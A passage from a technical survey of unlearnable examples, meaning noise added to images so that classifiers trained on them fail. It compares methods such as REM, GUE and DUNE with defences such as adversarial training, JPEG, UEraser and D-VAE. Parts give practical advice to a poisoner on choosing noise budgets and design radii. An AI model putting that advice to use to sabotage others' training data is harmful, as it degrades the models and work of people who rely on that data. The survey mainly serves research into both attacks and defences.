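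$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\mu_i\|_\infty\le r}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\mu_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

A trainer who makes the right-hand side small also makes the loss on the clean training images small, without ever seeing them.

In practice a much smaller radius is often enough. Fu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise at a budget of 8/255. Clean test accuracy was 13.20% with ordinary training, but adversarial training raised it to 71.43% at a radius of 2/255 and 88.62% at 4/255, the latter less than a percentage point below a model trained on clean images at the same radius. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, a radius of 1/255 recovered almost all of the accuracy (71.47% against 71.90% for clean images, and 74.88% against 76.20%).

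Adversarial training searches near each perturbed image for points where the loss is still high. As the search radius grows, the training loss curve for perturbed images merges with the curve for clean ones, so the model again has errors to learn from.

### What the trainer pays

Fu and colleagues used ten search steps per batch, so each weight update takes 11 passes per image instead of one. Over 40,000 updates with 128 images each, that comes to about 56 million passes, eight times the work of making the error-minimising noise.

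The trainer also loses accuracy, because the model has to ignore faint patterns that really do help to recognise objects. These are the accuracies that Fu and colleagues measured for models trained on clean images:

| Adversarial radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 76.27% | 80.66% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 68.91% | 72.52% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 64.50% | 66.62% |
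| 8/255 | 84.79% | 58.27% | 53.12% |

Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, which matches the usual noise budget, lowers accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 but by more than 27 on the ImageNet subset. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that at 16/255, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell to 60.15%.

That paper calls it "a practical victory" for its noise that adversarial training places such a burden on the trainer and still doesn't fully restore accuracy, but the victory comes mostly from the burden of the defence. At 8/255, the model reached 79.25% accuracy on the perturbed images and 80.59% on clean ones, so the noise itself lowered accuracy by only 1.34 points.

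### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimising noise (REM) to keep the loss low even after the trainer's search. The poisoner guesses the trainer's radius and builds the noise for it. With $r'$ for this design radius and $t$ for a random image transformation, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_t\ \max_{\|\mu_i\|_\infty\le r'}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\mu_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

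The innermost maximum imitates the trainer's search. The minimum around it finds noise that keeps the loss low despite that search, and the outer minimum trains the surrogate. For each batch, the poisoner runs these loops:

1. Apply five random transformations to the images with their current noise. On CIFAR-10, these are the flips and crops that trainers normally use.
2. For each transformed version, run ten PGD steps to find the worst change within the design radius.
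3. Average the gradients of the loss at the five resulting points, and use the average for one PGD step that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat the first three steps ten times.
5. Transform the images once more, find the worst change again, and update the surrogate on the result.

The maximum has no formula that the poisoner could differentiate, so in step 3 the poisoner treats the worst change as fixed while computing the gradient.

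Averaging over transformations was essential against adversarial training. At a training radius of 4/255, noise built for that radius left models with 48.16% accuracy with averaging and 89.41% without it. Fu and colleagues conclude that ordinary augmentation can defeat the unaveraged noise, but their results show this only when augmentation is combined with adversarial training. With ordinary training and the same augmentation, the unaveraged noise was stronger, leaving 18.55% accuracy compared with 27.09% for the averaged noise.

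### Why the budget must exceed the radius

The logistic classifier used earlier, with weights $(1,-2)$, shows the problem. Noise of 0.1 raises its score on the input $(0.2,\,0.3)$ from $-0.4$ to $-0.1$, and a change of radius $r$ can then lower the score by $3r$.

| Trainer's radius | Score after the worst change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.744 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.826 |
| 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.913 |
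| 0.15 | −0.55 | 1.005 |

At a radius of 0.10, the trainer's change cancels the noise, so the loss is the same as for the clean input. Some of the noise's effect remains only if the radius is smaller.

The same holds for any classifier. If the design radius is at least as large as the budget, removing the noise is one of the changes the trainer can make, so the loss under the worst change can't be lower than the loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues infer that such noise would fail even against ordinary training. Their inequality doesn't establish this, because it applies only to the loss after the trainer has searched for the worst change, a step that ordinary training doesn't include.

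They recommend a design radius of half the budget. Their CIFAR-10 results, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, suggest going slightly lower:

| Training radius | Error-minimising | REM built for 2/255 | REM built for 3/255 | REM built for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.20% | 20.60% | 20.67% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 22.08% | 22.60% | 25.11% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 71.43% | 25.41% | 27.29% | 30.69% |
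| 3/255 | 87.71% | 46.18% | 30.85% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 88.62% | 75.14% | 47.51% | 48.16% |

Noise built for 3/255 did better than noise built for 4/255 at every training radius, including on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-100, noise built for 4/255 did better when the trainer used that radius (27.10% accuracy against 41.43%). Making the noise robust to adversarial training weakens it against an ordinary trainer. In the first row, REM built for 4/255 leaves twice as much accuracy as plain error-minimising noise.

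REM's effectiveness also depends on the victim's architecture. At a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 40.65% accuracy, a VGG-16 65.23% and a DenseNet-121 81.48%, which is within two points of the DenseNet's accuracy on clean images.

A small share of clean images weakens the noise a great deal. When Fu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 with REM built for 4/255, a model trained at that radius reached 88.09% accuracy. Training on only the clean 20% gave 79.41%, and training on a fully clean dataset gave 89.51%, so the noise removed only about 14% of the accuracy gain the other images would have provided if clean. But at a training radius of 2/255, the noise removed the entire gain.

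### Random changes in place of worst-case ones

REM uses the worst-case search both to make the noise and to train the surrogate. *Stable Unlearnable Example* tests which use matters. The accuracies are for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

| Changes used to train the surrogate | Changes used to make the noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case | worst-case (REM) | 46.72% |
| none | worst-case | 88.28% |
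| worst-case | none | 37.90% |
| worst-case | random (stable noise) | 30.26% |

The noise is useless unless the surrogate is adversarially trained. Searching for worst-case changes while generating the noise makes it less effective, although this search takes up nearly all of REM's computation. The stable method instead draws changes at random from the same range. The paper suggests that noise made against worst-case changes fits them too closely because they are all alike.

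The paper also measures how well surrogates and noise saved at various points in a REM run withstand adversarial changes. Protection was better when the surrogate was more robust, but worse when the noise was more robust. These correlations are weaker evidence than the table, since both quantities change together during the run.

Under adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255, models reached 31.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with stable noise and 48.16% with REM. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100 (20.25% against 27.10%) and on the ImageNet subset (37.82% against 41.66%).

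### The two-stage method

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, also conclude that the surrogate has to be robust. Their method has two stages for each batch. In the first, the poisoner makes ordinary error-minimising noise with ten PGD steps and no adversary. In the second, the poisoner adversarially trains the surrogate on the perturbed images, with an extra penalty for each clean image:

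$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f'(x_i)_k-\frac1K\Big)^2 .$$

$K$ is the number of classes and $f'(x_i)_k$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$. With ten classes, the penalty is zero if the surrogate gives each class 10%, and 0.09 if it is certain of one class. The penalty therefore discourages the surrogate from learning to recognise clean images. REM's surrogate still learned to do so to a considerable extent.

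Fang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, their noise left the victim with lower accuracy than REM did at every adversarial training radius they tested. Accuracy was 15.38% against REM's 30.04% at a radius of 2/255, and 23.12% against 48.16% at 4/255. With ordinary training it was 12.71%, so making the noise robust to adversarial training did not make it less effective against ordinary training. The noise took 5.6 hours to make, about a quarter of the time REM took.

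The size of the improvement depends on the surrogate and the random seed. Averaged over five victim architectures at 4/255, accuracy was about 23 points lower than with REM when both methods used a ResNet-18 surrogate, but only two points lower with a ResNet-50. REM accuracies on a ResNet-18 were 42.31%, 47.42% and 48.16% across three seeds, and the main comparison uses the seed on which REM performed worst.

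Fang and colleagues do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the simpler noise search. The closest comparison is the third row of the table above, which uses a robust surrogate, with no adversary in the noise search and no penalty. That setup left 37.90%, so the penalty may well contribute, though the two papers' implementations differ in other ways.

The supplement to *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* says that Fu and colleagues' published code doesn't match their objective, because the code adversarially trains the surrogate. This is mistaken, since the algorithm in their paper includes that step and the objective implies it: the outer minimum applies to the loss after the trainer's change. The supplement's experiment is still useful. Removing the step raised accuracy at 4/255 from 48.16% to 88.70%, almost the same result as in *Stable Unlearnable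 Example*.

### GUE-AT: adversarial training inside the generator's game

Plain GUE already works against weak adversarial training, with 22.55% accuracy at a radius of 2/255, but at 4/255 accuracy rises to 76.96%. To prepare for a larger radius, Liu and colleagues assume that the trainer in their game uses adversarial training. They call the resulting method GUE-AT. The generator, the bounded loss and the update rule stay the same, but the trainer's loss becomes the TRADES loss:

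$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(F(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\mu\|_\infty\le r'}\text{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\mu)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second, weighted by $\lambda = 1$, measures how far a small change can shift the model's predictions. The surrogate and its ten-step copy both train on this loss, so the generator learns noise that a classifier can fit while keeping its predictions stable. The proof that an optimal strategy exists still holds because the new loss is continuous.

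The comparison with REM uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Noise | Ordinary training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36% | 92.41% | 89.82% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 22.55% | 76.96% |
| GUE-AT built for 2/255 | 16.11% | 22.27% | 60.11% |
| REM built for 2/255 | 21.14% | 29.75% | 74.20% |
| GUE-AT built for 4/255 | 17.86% | 21.19% | 52.79% |
| REM built for 4/255 | 26.15% | 30.90% | 44.91% |

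Liu and colleagues emphasise that GUE-AT beats REM by 7 to 10 points at a radius of 2/255. Plain GUE beats REM by almost as much at that radius, so adding adversarial training to the game gained at most 1.4 points. The benefit is much larger at 4/255, where accuracy is 17 to 24 points lower with GUE-AT than with plain GUE.

REM is stronger when the trainer uses a radius of 4/255 and the poisoner built the noise for that radius. If the poisoner built the noise for 2/255 and the trainer uses 4/255, GUE-AT is stronger by 14 points of accuracy. GUE-AT also leaves less accuracy than REM when the trainer does not use adversarial training. In published results, stable noise leaves less accuracy than GUE-AT at both radii, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the two.

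### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhu and colleagues tested more noise and larger radii than the earlier papers. All the results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. EntF is a 2023 attack that makes the features of different classes overlap, and MI-UE is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

| Noise | Ordinary | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
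| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| GUE | 12.04% | 17.66% | 71.21% | 86.54% | 84.37% |
| REM | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Stable | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

(The identical figures for REM and stable noise at 8/255 may be a copying error.)

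REM and stable noise stop working somewhere between 4/255 and 6/255, beyond half the budget. MI-UE is the only noise in the table that does serious damage at 6/255, and it still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points at 8/255. This doesn't contradict the theory, because although a low adversarial loss guarantees a low loss on the clean training images, training isn't guaranteed to reach a low adversarial loss.

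*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUNE, which adds a colour shift to the usual noise by giving each class its own brightness offset for the red, green and blue channels. Under adversarial training, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 24.96% with DUNE, 32.43% with stable noise, 59.12% with REM and 77.32% with GUE. On a VGG-19, accuracy was 21.72% with DUNE but 65.03% with stable noise, slightly higher than with REM. The advantage of stable noise over REM may therefore depend on the victim model resembling the ResNet-18 surrogate.

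DUNE's robustness comes almost entirely from the colour shift. Accuracy under adversarial training was 77.50% without the shift and 28.96% with the shift alone. The 8/255 limit doesn't apply to the shift, which Wang and colleagues restrict only through measures of visual similarity. Adversarial training with a radius smaller than the shift can't cancel it, for the same reason that REM's budget must exceed the radius. DUNE's results therefore support making larger changes to the image more than they support its noise within the 8/255 limit.

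*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy for adversarial training on images with noise based on the Bayes error, and describes this as 21.5% lower than training on the original images. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the noise, because the baseline of about 96% is only plausible for ordinary training, so part of the drop comes from adversarial training itself.

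### Choosing a radius without knowing the other side's

In the table by Zhu and colleagues, the lowest accuracy across the types of noise rises from 29.77% at a training radius of 4/255 to 45.55% at 6/255 and 70.56% at 8/255. For a trainer who doesn't know which noise is present, the safest choice is therefore a radius equal to the suspected budget, though this lowers accuracy by about nine points if the images turn out to be clean. A radius of 4/255, common in published tests, is a poor choice because REM, stable noise and MI-UE all still work against it.

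On larger images, where a radius of 8/255 reduces accuracy far more, it makes sense to start at 1/255 or 2/255 and increase the radius only if the model still fails. The trainer needs a few hundred clean images to check whether it fails. The trainer can also use them to test a second architecture, which may help as much as a larger radius.

The poisoner has to choose REM's design radius before the trainer chooses a training method, and half the perturbation budget or slightly less is sensible. Stable noise is usually a better choice than REM because it also does more damage under ordinary training, which most trainers are likely to use. The poisoner should test either noise on an architecture other than the surrogate's.

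Raising the noise budget helps more than refining the noise, if the owner can accept more visible changes. Fu and colleagues built REM for a radius of 8/255 with a budget of 16/255, and a model adversarially trained at that radius reached only 36.37% accuracy. To be sure of cancelling such noise, the trainer would need a radius of 16/255, which greatly reduces the model's accuracy even on clean images.

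Since the trainer can try different radii, the poisoner should judge a method by the highest accuracy the trainer reaches at any radius, not by the accuracy at the radius the method was built for. In the table by Zhu and colleagues, this highest accuracy is at least 85% for every noise except MI-UE, which holds it to about 71%.

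## Cleaning, compressing and detecting poisoned data

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy even on clean images, so anyone training a model has good reason to try other defences first. Those that need the least computation alter each image as the program loads it. Others clean the whole dataset before training or change how the network learns.

### Ordinary augmentation

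Most trainers already crop and flip their images at random. Three common additions are Cutout, which erases a patch of the image; Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. None of them restores much of the accuracy lost to the noise. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy under GUE was 11.83% with Mixup, 14.71% with Cutout and 19.84% with CutMix, compared with 13.25% without them. Under error-minimising noise, the highest accuracy with these additions was 58.51% in the tests by Huang and colleagues and 31.14% in those by Qin and colleagues.

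These augmentations preserve the link between noise and label. Erasing a patch of an image leaves the noise in the rest of the image, and blending two images blends their noise in the same proportion as their labels.

### Augmentation that raises the loss

UEraser, a defence from the same group as APBench, uses much stronger changes. It alters brightness and contrast in smooth random patterns and shuffles the three colour channels. The stronger version, UEraser-Max, makes five altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss:

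$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{k=1,\dots,5}\mathcal{L}\big(F(A_{i,k}(x_i+\delta_i);\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $A_{i,k}$ is a random augmentation. If the noise survives in four copies and breaks in the fifth, the model trains on the fifth, where it has to use the image. Adversarial training follows the same reasoning, but UEraser-Max needs no gradient search, and its colour changes can be far larger than 8/255.

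Results for UEraser vary widely between studies. Under error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues reported 93.61% accuracy with UEraser, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reported 86.37%, and *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), reported 67.11%. (This is not the group that designed linearly separable noise.) Training length may explain part of the gap, because Qin and colleagues trained UEraser-Max for 300 epochs, while Yu, Wang and colleagues normally trained for 60. On 100 ImageNet classes, Qin and colleagues got 44.07% and Yu, Wang and colleagues got 3.82%.

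Strong augmentation also helps without the search for the worst copy. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* uses the changes common in contrastive learning, including colour shifts and random greyscale, which raised accuracy under error-minimising noise from 10.09% to 75.62%. The paper then adds a cheap form of adversarial noise:

1. Adversarially train a small two-layer network on the perturbed images.
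2. Use it once to compute, for each image, the small change that raises its loss the most.
3. Add these fixed changes to the images and train the real model with strong augmentation.

This raised accuracy to 88.01%, and computing the changes on the small network was more than three times faster than on a ResNet-18. The fixed changes alone were almost useless, with an accuracy of 10.72%. Against REM, adding them to the augmentation did not improve on the 79.21% accuracy reached with augmentation alone.

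A poisoner can also prepare for augmentation. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that augmentation can raise the accuracy of a model trained on unlearnable examples from 21.3% to 66.1%. To counter this, it chooses an augmentation for each class and computes the noise on images altered that way, using a surrogate model designed to capture the effect. A known augmentation is easier to prepare for than UEraser-Max, which makes several random copies of each image during training and picks the one with the highest loss.

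### Greyscale, JPEG and fewer colour levels

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tests simple compression methods against 12 kinds of noise and finds that all 12 are vulnerable. The trainer compresses every training image once and then trains as usual. Each compression method removes a different kind of noise.

Greyscale replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one brightness value, $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. Noise of +8 steps in red and −4 in green changes the brightness by only 0.04 steps, so it disappears, while noise of +8 in all three channels changes it by the full 8 steps. Greyscale removes coloured noise and keeps the shapes in the image.

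JPEG splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Qin and colleagues used a low quality setting of 10, which removes most of the fine detail in both the noise and the image.

Bit-depth reduction limits each colour value to fewer levels. Two bits give four levels, each covering 64 of the original 256 steps. If pixel values are spread evenly, noise of 8 steps pushes about one pixel in eight over a boundary, and the change in those pixels grows to 64 steps or more. The average shift over a region is then at least as large as before, which may be why coarse noise often survives this treatment.

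According to *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, the texture of the noise depends on how much the surrogate was trained. A surrogate with little training tends to produce coarse, coloured noise, which greyscale removes, while a fully trained one produces fine noise, which requires JPEG compression. Qin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 mostly agree with this. With greyscale, accuracy reached 92.03% under error-minimising noise but only 11.01% under targeted adversarial noise, whose surrogate is fully trained. JPEG raised accuracy under targeted adversarial noise to 84.08%.

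The rule is too unreliable for choosing a method. Yu and colleagues got 19.50% with greyscale under error-minimising noise, more than 70 points below the other result, though both groups used a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The two groups' noise may have differed in colour. On SVHN, greyscale left accuracy under REM at 19.59%, while JPEG raised it to 90.58%. Across the nine attacks that Qin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 11% to 92% with greyscale and from 69% to 85% with JPEG. JPEG is therefore the safer first choice, although greyscale gives higher accuracy when it works.

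A larger noise budget helps the poisoner more against a trainer who compresses images or converts them to greyscale than against an ordinary trainer. When Qin and colleagues doubled the budget for error-minimising noise to 16/255, accuracy fell from 80.72% to 55.96% with JPEG compression and from 92.03% to 76.76% with greyscale.

Results on larger images conflict. Qin and colleagues used JPEG compression against error-minimising noise on their ImageNet subset and reached only 31.73% accuracy, less than half that of a model trained on clean images. Yu and colleagues report 72.44% for the best of the three compression methods. Their ImageNet figure for REM, 58.13%, is identical to their CIFAR-100 figure and probably a copying error, so it can't be used to resolve the conflict.

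A data owner who expects compression can optimise the poisoning noise to survive it. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tests such adaptive noise and finds that it does not fully protect the data.

### Purification with a diffusion model

AVATAR, a defence from 2023, cleans the dataset with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images back into natural ones in small steps. The trainer adds random noise to each perturbed image and then runs the model's denoising steps. The random noise masks the poisoner's pattern, and the model fills in what a natural image would look like.

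Too little random noise leaves the pattern in place, and too much destroys the picture. Qin and colleagues started from step 60 of a 1,000-step process, which keeps most of the content. Accuracy recovered to 75.62% under error-minimising noise and 82.42% under REM. Yu and colleagues got 89.54% and 86.06% respectively. With clean images given the same treatment, accuracy was 89.61%, so in their test the error-minimising noise had almost no remaining effect on accuracy.

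Both groups used a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, the dataset that the poisoner had perturbed. A trainer who had the clean images would not need the perturbed ones, so these results are closer to a best case than to a realistic test. Someone cleaning photographs of rare birds, for example, would have to use a diffusion model trained on other pictures. Wang and colleagues, who designed Shallow Semantic Camouflage, also consider the need for extra data and complex networks the main limit on generative purification.

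### Purification with a rate-constrained autoencoder

Yu and colleagues avoid the need for extra data by training the purifier on the perturbed images themselves. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a mean and a spread for each of a set of hidden numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an image $\hat x$ from values $z$ drawn at random accordingly. Training minimises

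$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(\text{KL}(z\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)),\,\kappa\big).$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt image. The second limits how much information $z$ can carry by penalising its distance from plain random noise when that distance is above a target $\kappa$. With a low target, the decoder can't reproduce everything in the image.

The theory explains why it tends to leave out the poison. Suppose a feature has a different average in each of two classes, and let $r$ be half the distance between the averages divided by the spread within a class. A strong shortcut has a large $r$. After rescaling the feature to zero mean and unit variance, its distance from a standard normal distribution satisfies

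$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ \text{KL}\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2).$$

A weak feature with $r=0.5$ has a distance of at most 0.11, while a shortcut with $r=10$ has a distance of at least 1.61, so the limit on information distorts the shortcut far more. It would distort a real feature just as much if that feature predicted the class equally well. The method therefore relies on natural features that predict the class less well than the noise does.

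The noise is also faint, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. Models trained on VAE reconstructions had higher test accuracy than models trained on JPEG images of similar quality.

For the complete method, D-VAE, Yu and colleagues add a second decoder that estimates the noise. Its input is $z$ plus a learned vector for the image's class, and it learns to match the residual $x-\hat x$, the part that the main decoder failed to reproduce. Purification then goes as follows:

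1. Train D-VAE on the perturbed images with a low information target (1.0 on CIFAR-10). The reconstructions are poor, so most of the noise ends up in the residual.
2. Subtract the estimated noise from every image.
3. Train a new D-VAE on the result with a higher target (3.0), which gives better reconstructions.
4. Subtract the newly estimated noise.
5. Pass the images through the second network once more, keep the reconstructions, and train the classifier on them.

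A trainer without clean images can use the size of the reconstruction error to set the targets. Yu and colleagues aim for a typical error of 20 to 25 steps out of 255 in the first stage and about 8 to 10 in the second, which is slightly larger than the noise itself.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on purified images reached 91.42% accuracy when the images had been poisoned with error-minimising noise and 86.38% when they had been poisoned with REM, the lowest result across eight attacks. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy was 74.80% and 72.56% respectively. These results come from the purification method's inventors, and the attacks did not include DeepConfuse or any other noise generator.

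Different parts of the method matter for different attacks. Removing the first stage did not reduce accuracy under error-minimising noise, which was 91.85% without it, but reduced accuracy from 91.20% to 66.76% under linearly separable noise, whose large coloured blocks survive reconstruction. Under REM, subtracting the estimated noise without the final reconstruction gave an accuracy of only 23.84%.

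The second decoder can also copy an attack. Yu and colleagues added its estimates of error-minimising noise to clean CIFAR-10 images, and a model trained on the resulting images reached 9.6% accuracy on clean test data. They report that access to 1% of the perturbed dataset is enough to make new unlearnable examples this way.

### Is generator noise easier to remove?

The benchmark by Qin and colleagues tests DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise and REM against the same defences. The table shows the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the benchmark's rating of how much time each defence takes. All the noise is sample-wise.

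| Defence | Cost | DeepConfuse | Error-minimising | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | low | 15.19% | 20.78% | 17.47% |
| Cutout | low | 19.94% | 18.79% | 21.96% |
| CutMix | low | 17.91% | 22.28% | 26.22% |
| Mixup | low | 25.07% | 31.14% | 43.07% |
| Gaussian blur | low | 16.10% | 14.71% | 21.80% |
| Bit-depth reduction | low | 67.73% | 37.94% | 58.60% |
| Greyscale | low | 85.55% | 92.03% | 92.27% |
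| JPEG | low | 83.57% | 80.72% | 85.44% |
| UEraser-Max | high | 92.17% | 93.61% | 92.43% |
| AVATAR | high | 82.10% | 75.62% | 82.42% |
| Adversarial training (8/255) | high | 76.85% | 82.51% | 77.46% |

It is unclear from the data whether DeepConfuse noise or error-minimising noise is harder to remove overall. DeepConfuse noise was easier to remove with bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and AVATAR, but harder with greyscale, UEraser-Max and adversarial training. When the trainer uses the best defence for each, the three accuracies are within 1.5 points of each other.

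The accuracy a defence restores can also differ more between papers than between the two kinds of noise within one paper. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, greyscale restored accuracy under DeepConfuse to 93.07%, 7.5 points above the figure in the table.

DeepConfuse is also a narrow test of generators. Qin and colleagues used its published, already trained generator, and their code supports it only on CIFAR-10. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* includes ShortcutGen, but none of these comparisons covers GUE. If the texture of the noise depends mainly on the surrogate, as *Image Shortcut Squeezing* argues, a generator has no particular advantage or disadvantage against compression. DeepConfuse and error-minimising noise both come from surrogates that start untrained, which would explain why greyscale works well on both in this benchmark.

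The defences carry over to other victim models. Qin and colleagues used greyscale against error-minimising noise and recovered between 77% and 86% accuracy on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two smaller networks. But greyscale did nothing against noise designed for contrastive learning, probably because contrastive training already turns some images grey. AVATAR restored accuracy in that setting to between 82% and 84%.

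### Staged training

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) changes the training procedure instead of the images. It reports that a network at first learns from both the image and the noise but soon gets stuck learning the noise, because its shallow layers pick up the noise pattern and pass it on to the deeper layers. The paper's remedy, Progressive Staged Training, holds back learning in the shallow layers when the network's features show signs of this problem.

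The explanation fits earlier findings that useful features can appear early and then fade, and that freezing a pretrained network's first blocks recovers much of the lost accuracy. Unlike early stopping, staged training lets the deeper layers continue to improve. It can't help much if the noise prevents useful features from forming at all, as class-wise error-minimising noise seems to do.

### Projecting out what a linear model can see

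Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turn linear separability against the poisoner. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which gives one weight vector per class, and then removes from every image the part that lies along these vectors. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions, the cleaned image is

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-QQ^{\top}x .$$

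A classifier with the single weight vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$ gives the input $(1,\,2)$ a score of 2.2. Subtracting $2.2\times(0.6,\,0.8)$ from the input leaves $(-0.32,\,0.24)$, which scores zero and so gives the classifier no information. On CIFAR-10, this method removes at most ten of the 3,072 directions.

Projection works well if the noise lies in the few directions it removes, as it does when each class shares one pattern. Sample-wise noise spreads over many more directions. Yu and colleagues combined projection with strong augmentation and CutMix, and recovered 86.46% accuracy under an attack that changes a single pixel, but only 65.17% under error-minimising noise and 33.81% under REM. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the same treatment reduced accuracy from 77.61% to 33.12%. With a hundred classes, the projection can remove up to a hundred directions, which also contain much of the real image.

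### Detecting a poisoned dataset

For trainers without clean images, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposes two tests.

In the simple-network test, the trainer fits a linear or two-layer network to the dataset and flags it as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. Such networks can't fit natural photographs well, but they can fit most of the noise. The two-layer network reached a training accuracy of 57.33% on clean CIFAR-10, 99.77% under error-minimising noise and 99.41% under REM. A three-layer network would fit clean images too well for the test to work.

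In the bias-shift test, the trainer shifts every pixel value up or down by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, and measures its accuracy on held-out images without the shift. The shift ruins most of what the model could learn from the picture, but the model can still learn the poison. When 0.5 was subtracted, accuracy was 49.08% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97.85% on the six poisoned versions.

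The paper supports the first test with a theorem about class-wise noise in which every pixel value is randomly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. For $N$ images with $d$ values each and $C$ classes, a linear classifier can separate the perturbed dataset with probability at least

$$1-NC\big(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\big).$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of images, the guarantee would become useful only if each image had roughly 250,000 values, about as many as a colour image of 290 by 290 pixels. The experiment is much more convincing, because a linear classifier that used the noise patterns as its weights correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images.

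At the 70% threshold, none of the tests flagged a clean dataset. The two-layer network and the negative shift each missed one poisoned dataset, the positive shift missed two, and the linear network missed six. But the paper used only three clean datasets, so the true false-alarm rate could still be over 60%. A fixed threshold would also wrongly flag easy clean data such as MNIST, where a linear classifier gets more than 90% of the digits right. The trainer needs a comparable clean dataset to know what accuracy to expect.

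Three conditions weaken the tests:

- With 60% of the images perturbed, the negative shift still flagged every attack. At 40% it missed three of the five, including REM.
- Strong augmentation hides the poison. With it, the two-layer network reached 27.41% on clean CIFAR-10 and 27.28% under error-minimising noise, so the trainer should turn it off for the test.
- The tests judge a whole dataset and don't identify the perturbed images. Yu and colleagues also used D-VAE to pick out individual images in a mixture.

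The paper reports no results for generator noise, but the linear test would probably flag DeepConfuse, because a linear classifier can fit nearly all of the images DeepConfuse perturbs.

### An order for trying the defences

Zhang and colleagues find that researchers still test most protections mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all, so a determined trainer may get higher accuracy from protected data than the published figures.

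A defence also costs accuracy if the images turn out to be clean. On clean CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gave 94.57%, Yu and colleagues lost less than 2.5 points with D-VAE, greyscale or UEraser, about 5 with AVATAR, and about 9 with JPEG or adversarial training. A trainer with a few hundred clean images for validation could proceed in this order:

1. Train normally and measure accuracy on the clean images after every epoch. This reveals whether there is a problem and whether stopping early is enough. If a suitable pretrained network exists, start from it and freeze its early blocks.
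2. Train once on JPEG images and once on greyscale ones, and keep the better model. Each costs only one ordinary training run.
3. For small images, try UEraser-Max with a long training schedule.
4. For larger images, or to train several models on the same data, purify the dataset once with D-VAE.
5. Use diffusion purification if a model trained on similar pictures is already available.
6. Turn to adversarial training last.

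Projection is worth trying before step 3 if the noise appears to be class-wise and there are few classes.

Without clean images, the trainer can run the detection tests but can't tell which defence has worked, because a model that relies on leftover noise will still score well on held-out perturbed images. Choosing the defence with the best worst-case performance then makes sense. Among defences that need no extra data, D-VAE looks best in the published results, though these all come from the group that developed it.
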